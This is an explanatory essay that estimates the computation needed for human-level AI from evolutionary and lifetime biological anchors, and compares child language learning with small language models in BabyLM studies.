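About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. Shulman and Bostrom give each of them the 10⁵ neurons of a fruit fly, which is a high estimate, since most small insects may have only a few thousand. That makes 10²⁴ neurons, which they multiply by ten to cover all other animals, for a total of 10²⁵. Humans hardly affect this total, because before farming there were fewer than 10⁷ people with under 10¹¹ neurons each, or fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons altogether.

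They then ask how fast a computer would have to be to simulate all these neurons over a billion years of evolution in a single year. It would have to run a billion times faster than life, so the required speed is

10²⁵ neurons × 10⁹ × the cost of one neuron = 10³⁴ × the cost of one neuron

where the cost is the number of FLOP needed to simulate one neuron for one second. This depends on how much of the cell the model includes.

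| Type of model | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed needed, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Treats groups of neurons as single units | 1–10 | 10³⁴–10³⁵ |
| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10³⁷ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley (realistic electrical behaviour) | 1,200,000 | 10⁴⁰ |
| Divides each neuron into many compartments | 10⁹–10¹⁰ | 10⁴³–10⁴⁴ |

The paper gives the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. The upper end is right, but the lower end appears to be a mistake, because the paper's inputs give 10³⁴. Getting 10³¹ would require modeling each neuron with a thousandth of an operation per second, a thousand times less than the least demanding model the paper mentions.

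The mistake makes Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion slightly too mild. They concluded that even a century of computing progress at the pace of the time would not be enough, and with the corrected figure it falls short by a factor of about a thousand. When they wrote, the fastest computer, Japan's K computer, ran at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and ordinary computers took about 6.7 years to become ten times more powerful. At that pace, it would take about 100 years to reach 10³¹ FLOP/s, 120 years to reach 10³⁴ and nearly 190 years to reach 10⁴⁴.

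A faithful rerun of evolution would also face a speed limit that more computers can't remove. To simulate a billion years in one year, each simulated second has to pass in a billionth of a second. A signal takes roughly a millisecond to pass between neurons, so a simulated second contains about a thousand steps that must happen in order. A fast processor completes about five cycles in a billionth of a second. Even if it could do one neural step per cycle, simulating a billion years would take about two hundred years.

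### Cotra's evolution anchor

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report called *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. TAI stands for transformative AI, which she defined as AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This is a different standard from human-level intelligence, but she used the human brain as her guide to what such a system would need. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, she compared the training of an AI model with six biological quantities. The largest was the evolution anchor, the computation done by all nervous systems from the first neurons to modern humans.

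Her calculation needs three inputs. Nervous systems have existed for about 6 × 10⁸ years, which is roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. About 10²¹ animals were alive at an average moment. And the average animal did about 10⁴ FLOP/s, her figure for a nematode, a tiny worm. So

10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s = 10²⁵ FLOP/s

10²⁵ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

The hypothetical warehouse of chips that performs 10²⁰ FLOP/s would need about 30 trillion years to do this much.

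Shulman and Bostrom's figures are speeds, so comparing them with Cotra's total requires multiplying them by the number of seconds in a year. With the corrected lower end, their range becomes 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP. Cotra's estimate is just below this range.

The main reason is that she assumed simulating a neuron takes little computation. The best-studied nematode has 302 neurons, so 10⁴ FLOP/s per worm is about 33 FLOP/s per neuron. If each neuron needed the Hodgkin–Huxley model instead, simulating the same worms would bring the total to about 4 × 10⁴⁵ FLOP. Nobody knows which level of detail is right, and this choice alone can change the estimate by more than most of the corrections critics have proposed.

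### The cost of a world to evolve in

Several of these corrections appear in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a draft that Ahuja and Schmidt wrote during a mentorship programme in 2023. They point out that critics often confuse the computation that evolution actually used with the computation that people would need to simulate something like it. A simulation has to compute a physical world, whereas evolution took place in one that already existed.

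One critic, Jennifer Lin, argued that rerunning evolution would require an environment as complex as the Earth, a way to represent the huge range of brain designs that evolution tried, and bodies to connect those brains to the environment. She thought these requirements could account for a significant share of the total computation, but didn't estimate how much.

Another critic, Nuño Sempere, suggested some existing simulations for comparison. The hardware for the video game Minecraft can do about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, and Ahuja and Schmidt found a computer used to simulate the Earth's atmosphere that could do about 4 × 10¹³. Running these machines for the whole history of nervous systems would add 5 × 10²⁷ and 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, each at most a few trillionths of Cotra's total.

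But weather models don't include plants to eat or predators to escape, so these figures are of little use for estimating what evolving animals would need. A better test is to give the environment as much computation as the neurons, which would only double the total. Spread over the Earth's surface of 5 × 10¹⁴ square metres, the extra 10²⁵ FLOP/s would provide about 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s for every square ten metres on a side. That is roughly the power of a good graphics card, and enough to simulate quite a detailed landscape.

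The same budget gives each of the 10²¹ worms only 10⁴ FLOP/s to simulate everything it touches, smells and eats. If each worm needed 10¹¹ FLOP/s instead, the whole simulation would take about 10⁴⁸ FLOP, seven orders of magnitude more than Cotra's figure. Simulating the environment could therefore take a trivial share of the total computation or most of it, depending on how much detail small animals need.

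Ahuja and Schmidt spent about fifteen hours trying to work out the simplest environment in which intelligence could evolve. They gave up because they realised that any answer would be a guess about what evolution could have managed with rather than an estimate of what it used. Shulman and Bostrom think that a good environment for evolving intelligence would probably be quite unlike nature, with tasks chosen to reward reasoning. AI programs already learn in simple games and abstract mathematical worlds. Using robots in the real world would avoid the computation needed for simulation, but the important developments might take millions of years in real time.

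### A limit from energy

The forecaster Ege Erdil estimated the total without having to count animals. His post *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* starts from the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun and radiates back into space. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature.

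Ahuja and Schmidt set out his calculation. At 3 kelvin, about the temperature of outer space, erasing a bit takes at least 3 × 10⁻²³ joules. The Earth's energy budget is about 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year, so it could pay for about 10⁴⁷ erasures. Erdil then made four reductions:

- Each FLOP probably requires 100 to 1,000 erasures (2–3 orders of magnitude).
- Real physical systems use far more energy than the minimum (4–5 orders).
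- Most of the Earth's energy has nothing to do with evolution (2–3 orders).
- The Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin, not 3 (2 orders).

Together these leave a range of 10³⁴ to 10³⁷ FLOP a year. Erdil used 10³⁶, which gives 10⁴⁵ FLOP over a billion years. This is ten thousand times Cotra's estimate, but Erdil meant his figure as a safe maximum.

Ahuja and Schmidt tried to lower the maximum by assuming that all this energy powered computation as efficiently as it does in a human brain. They expected the result to be too high because most sunlight powers no computation. They got 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, or 2 × 10⁴⁰ when they used the whole body's energy needs instead of the brain's. Both estimates are below Cotra's.

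The draft's results are hard to reproduce. A brain uses about 20 watts, so if it does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, each FLOP takes 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules. At that rate, the Earth's energy over a billion years would be enough for about 2 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP, three million times the draft's larger figure. Its bounds must include further reductions that the draft doesn't explain. Applying only Erdil's reduction for energy that evolution never used gives between 2 × 10⁴⁴ and 2 × 10⁴⁵ FLOP, which is close to his own answer, so 10⁴⁵ is the more credible limit.

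Even this limit applies only to what evolution itself could have computed. Ahuja and Schmidt note that simulating a physical process can take more energy than the process itself, so rerunning evolution artificially could take more than the Earth's whole energy budget.

### An allowance for luck

All these estimates assume that one planet's worth of evolution is enough. If intelligence evolves on only one suitable planet in 10²⁰, a rerun of Earth's history would almost certainly fail to produce it. Engineers might then seem to need 10²⁰ times as much computation.

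A commenter replied that one long run is much more useful than many short ones from which someone picks the winner. Erdil then used the hard-steps model to estimate how much more useful it is, in the discussion under *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*. In that model, ten times as much time makes success 10ⁿ times as likely if there are n hard steps. Raising the chance from 10⁻²⁰ to roughly even odds therefore requires the run to be longer by a factor of about

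10^(20/n)

The run has to be 100 times longer with ten hard steps, about 2,000 times longer with six, and about 5 million times longer with three. Erdil got the figure of 10²⁰ planets from Hanson's model of how far apart expanding civilisations should be. Hanson considers anything from three to twelve hard steps plausible. Ahuja and Schmidt therefore put the correction at up to six orders of magnitude, which would raise Cotra's estimate to as much as 10⁴⁷ FLOP.

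However, the correction could be larger than six orders of magnitude. Watson's two or three hard steps would imply seven to ten orders, and a single hard step would imply twenty. But some of the hard steps may have come before the first neurons. Engineers don't have to repeat the origin of life or the evolution of photosynthesis, so if most of the improbability came from steps like these, the correction for the remaining steps is much smaller.

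Erdil also suggested that no correction may be necessary. If the abilities that matter for general intelligence appeared in the last few million years, they appeared too quickly to be a hard step, which should take hundreds of millions of years on average. This argument is weak because the wait for a hard step begins when the step becomes possible, not when the successful lineage starts to change. If some animal could have taken the step at any time in the last 300 million years, the wait was 300 million years, even if our ancestors completed the change in six million.

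### Why the figure may be far too high

Natural selection favours traits that lead to more descendants, and intelligence often doesn't. A larger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature. Where most animals die young, they have little time to benefit from learning. Much of the selection in Earth's history acted on other traits, such as immune defences and parasites' ways of evading them.

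Selection was also an inefficient search, even when it favoured intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom note that the same lethal mutations keep appearing, because nothing records that they have already failed. Populations can get stuck with a design that is better than all its near neighbours but much worse than a more distant one. An engineer could notice this and start again from a different design, or set gradually harder intelligence tests. The engineer could also probably judge a brain design from a short test, without simulating the animal's whole life.

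No one knows how large the reduction in computation would be. Shulman and Bostrom write that it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Reducing Cotra's estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOP by these amounts would leave 10³⁶, 10³¹ or 10¹⁶ FLOP, the last of which the K computer could do in one second.

Counting only our recent ancestors also gives a much lower figure. Ten million individuals with brains as powerful as ours, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, would have done about 2 × 10³⁶ FLOP in the six million years since the split from chimpanzees, about fifty thousand times less than Cotra's total. This lower figure would be the right comparison only if engineers could start from something equivalent to an ape's brain, which took evolution most of its time to produce.

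Ahuja and Schmidt report that another critic, Marius Hobbhahn, thought the evolution anchor should have a weight of 3% in Cotra's forecast, rather than the 10% she gave it, because he considered evolutionary algorithms so inefficient.

### Whether it is an upper bound

People have often used the evolution anchor as an upper limit on the computation needed for human-level AI, reasoning that engineers' methods should be at least as efficient as natural selection.

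The blog post *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* argues for counting atoms rather than neurons. Brain activity directly improves the brain when a child learns, but evolution improves a species' DNA. An animal's thoughts affect that DNA only by helping the animal survive and reproduce, as its heart, gut and surroundings also do. The post assumes 10²⁸ atoms in each of 10¹⁰ people, multiplies by 10⁶ to include other life and the environment, and allows one operation per atom per second for 10¹⁶ seconds. It gives the total as 10⁷⁰ operations, but these inputs multiply to 10⁶⁰, as Ahuja and Schmidt also found.

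| What the estimate includes | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| All neurons, on Cotra's inputs | 10⁴¹ |
| All neurons, on Shulman and Bostrom's inputs | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹ |
| Everything the Earth's energy could have computed, on Erdil's reductions | 10⁴⁵ |
| Cotra's neurons, with up to six orders of magnitude for luck | 10⁴¹ to 10⁴⁷ |
| Cotra's neurons, with detailed surroundings for every worm | 10⁴⁸ |
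| Every relevant atom | 10⁶⁰ |

Evolution acted on whole animals in their environments, as the post says, but an engineer doesn't need to copy all of that. A program can represent a heart with a few numbers, for example, because the simulation only has to track whether the heart keeps the animal alive. However, nobody can prove in advance which details are safe to leave out.

So 10⁴¹ FLOP is more defensible as a soft upper bound than as an amount that would certainly be enough. It could be several orders of magnitude too low if the simulation needed more realistic neurons or a more detailed environment, or if Earth was unusually lucky to evolve intelligence. Cotra did not treat it as certain either, since she reserved 10% of her forecast for the possibility that all six of her anchors were far too low. The inefficiencies of natural selection are large and well understood, and they seem more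 likely than not to outweigh the omissions, but this is a judgement because no one has measured either.

The argument from evolutionary algorithms therefore gives little reason to expect human-level AI soon. Rerunning evolution directly would take far more computation than is available. The argument works only if engineers can vastly reduce that amount, and nobody knows how to estimate by how much they could. The argument from problem difficulty doesn't depend on how much computation evolution used, and it still supports the modest conclusion that producing human-level intelligence is probably not extraordinarily hard.

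Engineers have in any case made progress by other methods. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, which on Cotra's figures is about as much computation as all the nervous systems on Earth performed in two seconds. A training run a thousand times larger would match about 35 minutes of evolution. Ahuja and Schmidt find it hard to take the anchor seriously when systems can do so much with so little computation. The comparison suggests that training a model is a far more efficient search than natural selection, but it overstates the difference because GPT-4 learned from text written by people whose brains had already evolved.

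## How long a person takes to grow up and learn

A newborn has the brain that evolution produced but almost none of an adult's abilities, and gaining them takes about two decades. During this time the brain grows, its connections form and then thin out, and the child gathers experience.

### Growth, pruning and experience

A newborn's brain is between a quarter and a third of its adult size. It roughly doubles in volume in the first year and is close to adult size by age six. Few of the added cells are neurons. Most of the growth comes from neurons extending branches and forming synapses, and from other cells wrapping the neurons' long fibres in myelin, a fatty insulation that speeds up signals.

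*Brain charts for the human lifespan* (Bethlehem, Seidlitz and colleagues, 2022) combined more than 120,000 brain scans from about 100,000 people. Grey matter, which contains the cell bodies and most synapses, peaked in volume just before age six. White matter, the insulated fibres that connect distant regions, kept growing until almost age 29.

The brain makes too many synapses and then removes the excess, a process called pruning. Huttenlocher and Dabholkar (1997), in *Regional differences in synaptogenesis in human cerebral cortex*, counted synapses in the brains of people who had died at various ages. In the region that processes sound, synapses were densest at about three months, and pruning had ended by age 12. In a frontal region involved in planning, density peaked after 15 months and pruning lasted into mid-adolescence. Petanjek and colleagues (2011) later found that pruning in the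 frontal cortex continues through the twenties. Both studies examined only a few dozen brains, so the exact ages are uncertain.

A child becomes more competent while losing synapses. Activity helps determine which synapses survive, so the number that remain is a poor measure of how much a person has learned.

Children need the right experience as well as physical growth to develop normal abilities. Nelson, Zeanah and colleagues (2007) studied 136 young children living in institutions in Romania and moved half of them, chosen at random, to foster families. At four and a half, the fostered children had an average IQ of 81, compared with 73 for the others, and those who had moved youngest tended to do best. Children who had always lived with their own families averaged 109, but that group was not randomly chosen and may have differed in other ways.

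### When the main abilities appear

Some abilities depend mostly on growth and others mostly on teaching. The World Health Organization followed children in five countries and found that nearly all of them first walked alone between 8 and 18 months, whatever their culture. Children learn to read only if someone teaches them.

*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites several studies in which children processed syntax much as adults do by the age of five. At about the same age, most children start to pass the false-belief test. In a typical version, a child watches a puppet put a sweet in a box and leave, and then sees someone move the sweet to a drawer. Three-year-olds usually expect the puppet to look in the drawer, while five-year-olds usually understand that it will look in the box.

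| Ability | Typical age |
|---|---|
| Walks alone | about 12 months |
| Says first words | about 12 months |
| Combines two words | 18–24 months |
| Passes the false-belief test | 4–5 years |
| Processes syntax much as adults do | about 5 years |
| Reads simple text, with teaching | 6–7 years |
| Has adult executive functions | 18–20 years |
| Hunts at peak skill, in societies that hunt | 30–35 years |

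The last row comes from *The life history of human foraging* (2020), in which Koster and colleagues analysed about 23,000 hunting records from 40 places. About twenty years is a fair estimate for becoming a typical competent adult, while mastering a difficult trade takes closer to thirty.

### Why childhood is so long

Chimpanzees usually have their first offspring at 13 or 14, and women in hunter-gatherer societies at about 19. Anthropologists disagree about what the extra years are for.

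Kaplan, Hill and colleagues (2000), in *A theory of human life history evolution*, argue that the long years of growing up are for learning. People live on foods that are nutritious but hard to get, such as large game and deeply buried roots. They eat more than they produce until their late teens, then make up the deficit over decades of skilled adulthood. The late peak in hunting skill fits this theory.

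Blurton Jones and Marlowe (2002) studied the Hadza of Tanzania to test whether foraging takes twenty years of practice. Some of the Hadza had spent years of their childhood at boarding school instead of in the bush, so the missed practice should have made them much worse at foraging. They did about as well as the others at digging up tubers and shooting arrows at a target. However, the tests didn't cover finding and tracking animals, which may take hunters longest to learn.

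Another explanation is that childhood is long partly because the brain uses energy that the body would need to grow faster. Kuzawa and colleagues (2014) combined brain scans with growth records and estimated that at about age five, the brain uses energy equal to 66% of what the whole body uses at rest. Children's bodies grow most slowly at the ages when their brains use the most energy. A third group of researchers thinks that the length of childhood needs no separate explanation. Mammals with longer adult lives generally mature later, and humans live long, perhaps because grandmothers who helped to feed their grandchildren left more descendants.

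These explanations are compatible, and learning probably accounts for some of the extra time but not all of it. So twenty years is a weak guide to how long learning itself must take for an AI. A machine with a power supply doesn't have to divide its energy between brain and body. A child also has to wait for things to happen and sees only one winter a year, while a model can process a century of weather records in an afternoon.

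### The lifetime anchor

Counting operations avoids some of these problems. The lifetime anchor assumes that human-level AI needs as much computation as one human brain performs from birth to adulthood. It depends on the brain's speed, which researchers can only estimate.

The most thorough attempt is by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who consulted more than thirty experts. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, starts from roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. He thinks the average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so signals cross synapses 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ times a second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for each crossing gives

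10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

A separate estimate for the neurons gives the same range, since the brain has about 10¹¹ of them and models of when a neuron fires take between 100 and 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron. He assumes that learning also fits within the range, and that other kinds of signalling, such as slow chemical signals, add little. He thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do what the brain does.

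Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so the lifetime total is

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

This is 10¹⁷ times less than Cotra's evolution anchor of 10⁴¹ FLOP. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from Carlsmith's range. Stopping at age 18 instead of 30 only reduces the total to about 6 × 10²³. Young children's brains have more synapses and use more energy than adults' brains, but that changes the speed by a factor of two or three at most.

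| Brain's speed, FLOP/s | Total over 30 years, FLOP | Time for a warehouse of chips at 10²⁰ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | under 2 minutes |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | about 3 hours |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | about 12 days |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | about 300 years |

The last row is an extreme case. Carlsmith gives less than a 10% chance that the brain's tasks require more than 10²¹ FLOP/s, though one very detailed neural-network model of a single neuron could imply that the whole brain needs about that much.

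Carlsmith also checked his range against the retina, the tissue at the back of the eye that does the first stage of visual processing. Moravec had estimated that a computer could do the retina's work with 10⁹ calculations a second. The brain is between a thousand and a million times larger, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use, which gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the whole brain. But Moravec assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion, and it does more. Modern neural networks that predict the retina's signals use 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which scales up to between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰ for the whole brain. These networks may use far more computation than the job needs, so Carlsmith treats them as weak evidence that his range is too low.

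He estimates how much computation would be enough, given the right software. He compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge to find out how many a new one might need. The count shows that a bridge can be built with that many bricks, but not that it needs them all or how to build it. The lifetime anchor also assumes that engineers have a learning method as efficient as a child's.

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, thought it unlikely that a transformative model could be trained with only as much computation as a brain does while a person grows up. Her central estimate for the brain was 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but she expected a transformative model to need about ten times as much because its design would be cruder. According to Epoch AI, her lifetime anchor, the estimate based on a person's development, covers the years from birth to 32 and comes to about 10²⁷ FLOP.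 That is a thousand times what a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would do in those years, and most of the difference appears to be an allowance for inefficiency. She then raised the figure to about 10²⁸ and gave the anchor only 5% of the weight in her forecast. One of her reasons was that a low figure would have given AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program, a substantial chance of being transformative, which it plainly was not.

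Her adjustment seems to be in the right direction, but nobody could have derived its size from biology. The 10²⁴ FLOP figure is best read as the computation needed to learn for a system that starts with a newborn's ability to learn, including whatever the newborn inherits. Several AI training runs have already used more than that.

### Words heard and words read

Children learn language from far fewer words than AI models do. According to *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (Feng and Frank, 2026), a child is exposed to 10 to 100 million words in early development, while many current language models are trained on 1 to 10 trillion, or ten thousand to a million times as many.

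Estimates of how many words children take in vary by source. Bazin and colleagues use a figure of about 50 million by the age of five. *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models via Implicit Structure* (2023) cites an estimate of 2 to 7 million words a year, which would come to 10 to 35 million by five and 40 to 140 million by twenty. Reading for an hour a day at four words a second adds about 5 million words a year, so a twenty-year-old who reads a lot may have taken in 200 million words.

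Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words and average about three-quarters of an English word. Many leading companies no longer publish how many tokens they train their models on, but in 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba reported about 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models. That is about 27 trillion English words, more than 500,000 times what a five-year-old has heard. A child who heard 7 million words a year would need almost four million years to hear that many.

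The comparison is unfair to the models for two reasons. First, they learn much more than a child does. Qwen3's training data, for example, covered 119 languages, as well as programming and science. Second, words are only a small part of what a child takes in.

### LeCun's four-year-old

In 2024 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that children actually receive more data than language models do. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. Each eye sends signals to the brain through about a million nerve fibres, a figure that Carlsmith also gives, and LeCun assumed that each fibre carries 10 bytes a second:

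16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million fibres × 10 bytes ≈ 10¹⁵ bytes

A large language model of the time trained on about 10¹³ tokens, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes at two bytes per token, so the child had received about fifty times as much data. LeCun concluded that text alone will not produce human-level AI and that machines need to learn from richer sources such as video.

The figure of 10 bytes a second per fibre is probably too high. Koch and colleagues (2006) recorded signals from guinea pig retinas and estimated that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second, or little more than one byte per fibre. LeCun used one byte in later talks, which reduces the child's total to about 10¹⁴ bytes. Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens, at three bytes each, also come to about 10¹⁴ bytes. The child's fiftyfold lead has disappeared, partly because the estimate has improved and partly because models now train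 on more text.

A more serious problem is that bytes don't measure what anyone learns. A television tuned to no channel fills the screen with random dots, which take more bytes to record than almost any film, and a child could watch them for four years without learning anything. The sentence "these berries are poisonous" takes up only about thirty bytes, but it can save the life of someone who would otherwise have eaten them.

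Much of what the eyes send is also repetition. Both eyes see nearly the same scene, and one moment looks much like the next. LeCun replies that repetition is useful, because a system that learns by predicting what comes next needs patterns to find. That's a good point, and it explains why random dots are useless. But in making it, he also concedes that the structure of the data matters rather than its size, and the calculation measures only size.

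Children born blind provide the clearest test of whether human-level intelligence requires the visual data that LeCun counted, because they receive none of it. Landau and Gleitman (1985), in *Language and Experience*, found that blind children learned to talk in much the same way as sighted children and used words like "look" and "see" sensibly. Blind children also grow up to have normal general intelligence. Hearing and touch evidently give them enough information, so most of a sighted child's visual data cannot be necessary for human-level intelligence.

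The total is far smaller if one counts only the information that people act on, instead of all the information that reaches them. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimated that human behaviour, from typing to solving puzzles, runs at only about 10 bits a second. Over a four-year-old's waking life, that is about 70 million bytes, less than a millionth of the optic nerve's total. This figure is probably much too low as a measure of learning, since people learn many things they never act on. Nobody knows where between the two estimates the right figure lies.

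LeCun's calculation shows that a child learns from much more than words, so the ratio of 500,000 exaggerates how efficiently children learn, though the calculation doesn't show by how much.

### What a model learned from one child's camera

In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Vong, Wang and colleagues took a more direct approach and gave a model some of what a child saw and heard. An Australian boy called Sam had worn a small camera on his head for a few hours at a time between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The researchers used 61 hours of the recordings, about 1% of his waking life in that period. They extracted 600,000 video frames and paired them with 37,500 transcribed utterances, most spoken by his parents.

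The model started with no knowledge of words or objects. It learned to give matching scores to frames and utterances that occurred together, and different scores to those that did not. To test it, the researchers showed it four frames and one word, such as "crib" or "ball". It picked the right frame 62% of the time for 22 words, where guessing would have scored 25%. CLIP, an OpenAI model that had learned from 400 million captioned images, scored 67% on the same test.

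This is impressive for 61 hours of data, and it is evidence that a learner can connect some words with things without special inherited knowledge. But the test was easy in some respects. The test frames came from the same home as the training data, and the score fell to about 35% when the researchers used pictures of unfamiliar examples on a plain background. The model also received words as written text, while Sam had to find them in a stream of sound. Most two-year-olds can say hundreds of words and are starting to combine them, which the model could not do.

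### BabyLM

BabyLM is an annual competition, started in 2023, to train language models on about as many words as a child encounters. Its two main tracks are Strict, which allows 100 million words, and Strict-Small, which allows 10 million. According to *ChapGTP, ILLC's Attempt at Raising a BabyLM* (2023), the organisers modelled the data on what children typically receive up to the age of 13. The corpus they provide mixes speech to children with children's stories, film subtitles, conversations and simple encyclopedia articles.

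The best-known test in the competition, BLiMP, measures grammar. It has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model passes an item if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Individual people agree with the official answers nearly 90% of the time, and the majority vote of a group agrees 96% of the time.

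The models do well on this test. Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-BERT, the best model they reviewed, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. GPT-BERT learns both by predicting the next word and by filling in missing words. The older GPT-2 design, which only predicts the next word, scored 75% after training on 100 million words.

Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, describe the most recent round with complete results, which received 32 models. They limited training to ten passes through the data, because earlier entrants had benefited from dozens of repetitions that no child would hear. Some entries matched a version of Meta's Llama with 70 billion parameters on BLiMP, although Llama had been trained on trillions of words. On broader tests of language understanding, they did worse than both Llama and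 people.

Yearly progress was modest. On the competition's average for language tasks, the best new Strict entry scored 58.4, while GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner, scored up to 63.0. In the Strict-Small track, the new winner scored 58.3 and GPT-BERT scored 57.3. Results from 2026 are partial but look similar. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) reports a Strict model that learns how to divide words into pieces and scores 78% on BLiMP, against 75% for the GPT-2 baseline.

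The competition's word limit is less strict than it looks, because some entrants prepare their data with large models. Only a third of the training text for GPT-BERT, a winning entry, came from the BabyLM corpus. The rest was educational web pages and passages that a large language model wrote in the style of a textbook. Edman and Fraser (2026) were in first place in the new multilingual track when they submitted *Qwenfant*, partly because they had a large model summarise and translate the training text. This isn't cheating, since children also learn from adults who simplify things for them, but the large models learned from trillions of words and the adults from about a hundred million.

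### What the small models fail to learn

BLiMP mostly covers constructions common in ordinary speech. Much of the scientific debate is about rare ones, because Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too few examples to learn them without inborn constraints. English questions are a standard case. To turn "the dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, a speaker moves the second "is" to the front, which gives "is the dog that is barking hungry?" A learner who had heard only simple sentences might think the rule was to move the first "is" and say "is the dog that barking is hungry?", but children almost never make this mistake.

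Language models of this size often prefer the wrong rule. Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-2 models trained on up to 50 million words scored barely above chance on questions, and that increasing the data from 10 to 50 million words didn't help. GPT-2 trained on 10 million words scored 65% on a wider test of such constructions. The researchers conclude that BabyLM has not refuted Chomsky's argument, but that the failures don't prove him right either, since a better design might succeed.

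The kind of language the models learn from also seems to matter little. Models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children scored the same on BLiMP as those trained on Wikipedia. Feng and Frank trained 144 small models on 100,000-word samples from the homes of 16 children. Each sample was between five days' and three weeks' worth of speech. Each model was better at predicting speech from the home it was trained on than from the others, but about 95% of that advantage came from words missing from its training data, such as names and household terms. The choice of home made little difference to the models' grammar.

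Other abilities seem to need far more data. Large language models can pick up a new task from a few examples in the user's instructions, without further training. Charpentier and colleagues found that BabyLM models can't do this reliably. They cite earlier research in which the mechanism behind this ability appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least 19 times the Strict track's limit. They also describe a study in which models trained on 100 million words were much worse than children at noticing when a remark is irrelevant or misleading.

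Adding images to the training data has not yet closed the gap, despite LeCun's argument. According to *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024), no entry that combined text with images beat the organisers' baselines. The only entry in that track a year later did not either. These results are weak evidence against LeCun's argument, because still pictures with captions are very different from a child's continuous view of a world they can touch and move through. Charpentier and colleagues also acknowledge that the way they supplied the images may have held the models back.

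### How efficient people are

The human advantage in learning ordinary grammar is much smaller than the raw ratio of 500,000. GPT-BERT gained five points when its data grew from 10 to 100 million words. If another tenfold increase added five more points, the model would match an individual person's score at about a billion words, twenty times what a five-year-old has heard. This estimate is rough because it extrapolates from only two results, and it ignores the model's repeated passes through its text. The human advantage may be far larger for rare constructions, where increasing the data over the same range hardly helped.

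Children learn from little data, but their brains do a lot of computation. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain does about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP in its first five years. Training a model takes about six FLOP per parameter per token. The Strict version of GPT-BERT has 120 million parameters and processed about 1.6 billion tokens, counting repetitions, so its training took around 10¹⁸ FLOP. The child's brain did more than 100,000 times as much, though some of that computation went to seeing, moving and keeping the body running. Even at the bottom of Carlsmith's range, the brain did over a thousand times as much as the model's training took.

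BabyLM therefore gives models about as many words as a child gets, but far less computation. More computation might make up for some of the missing data. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) found that larger models, stronger safeguards against memorising and combinations of several models could match a standard method with about a fifth of the data. They worked with 200 million tokens, close to BabyLM's scale. But Charpentier and colleagues saw no strong relationship between computation and scores in their text-only tracks, so computation probably helps only when the method can make good use of it. A newborn's brain already has such a method, at least partly because of its genes.

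## What is inherited before learning starts

A person's twenty years of growing up are the last stage of a far longer process. Hannun (2021), in *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, argues that evolution did most of the computation behind human intelligence, and Cotra's evolution and lifetime anchors imply the same. A child inherits only the results of that computation. These reach the child mainly through its genome, the complete set of DNA it received from its parents, and the genome's size limits how much can be passed on this way.

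### How much the genome can hold

DNA is a chain of base pairs. Each pair is one of four kinds, so recording it takes two bits. The human genome has about three billion of them:

3 × 10⁹ base pairs × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits, or about 750 megabytes

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, compared this capacity with the brain's wiring. He assumed 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses. Recording where one synapse leads means picking out one neuron from 10¹¹, which takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits:

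10¹⁴ synapses × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

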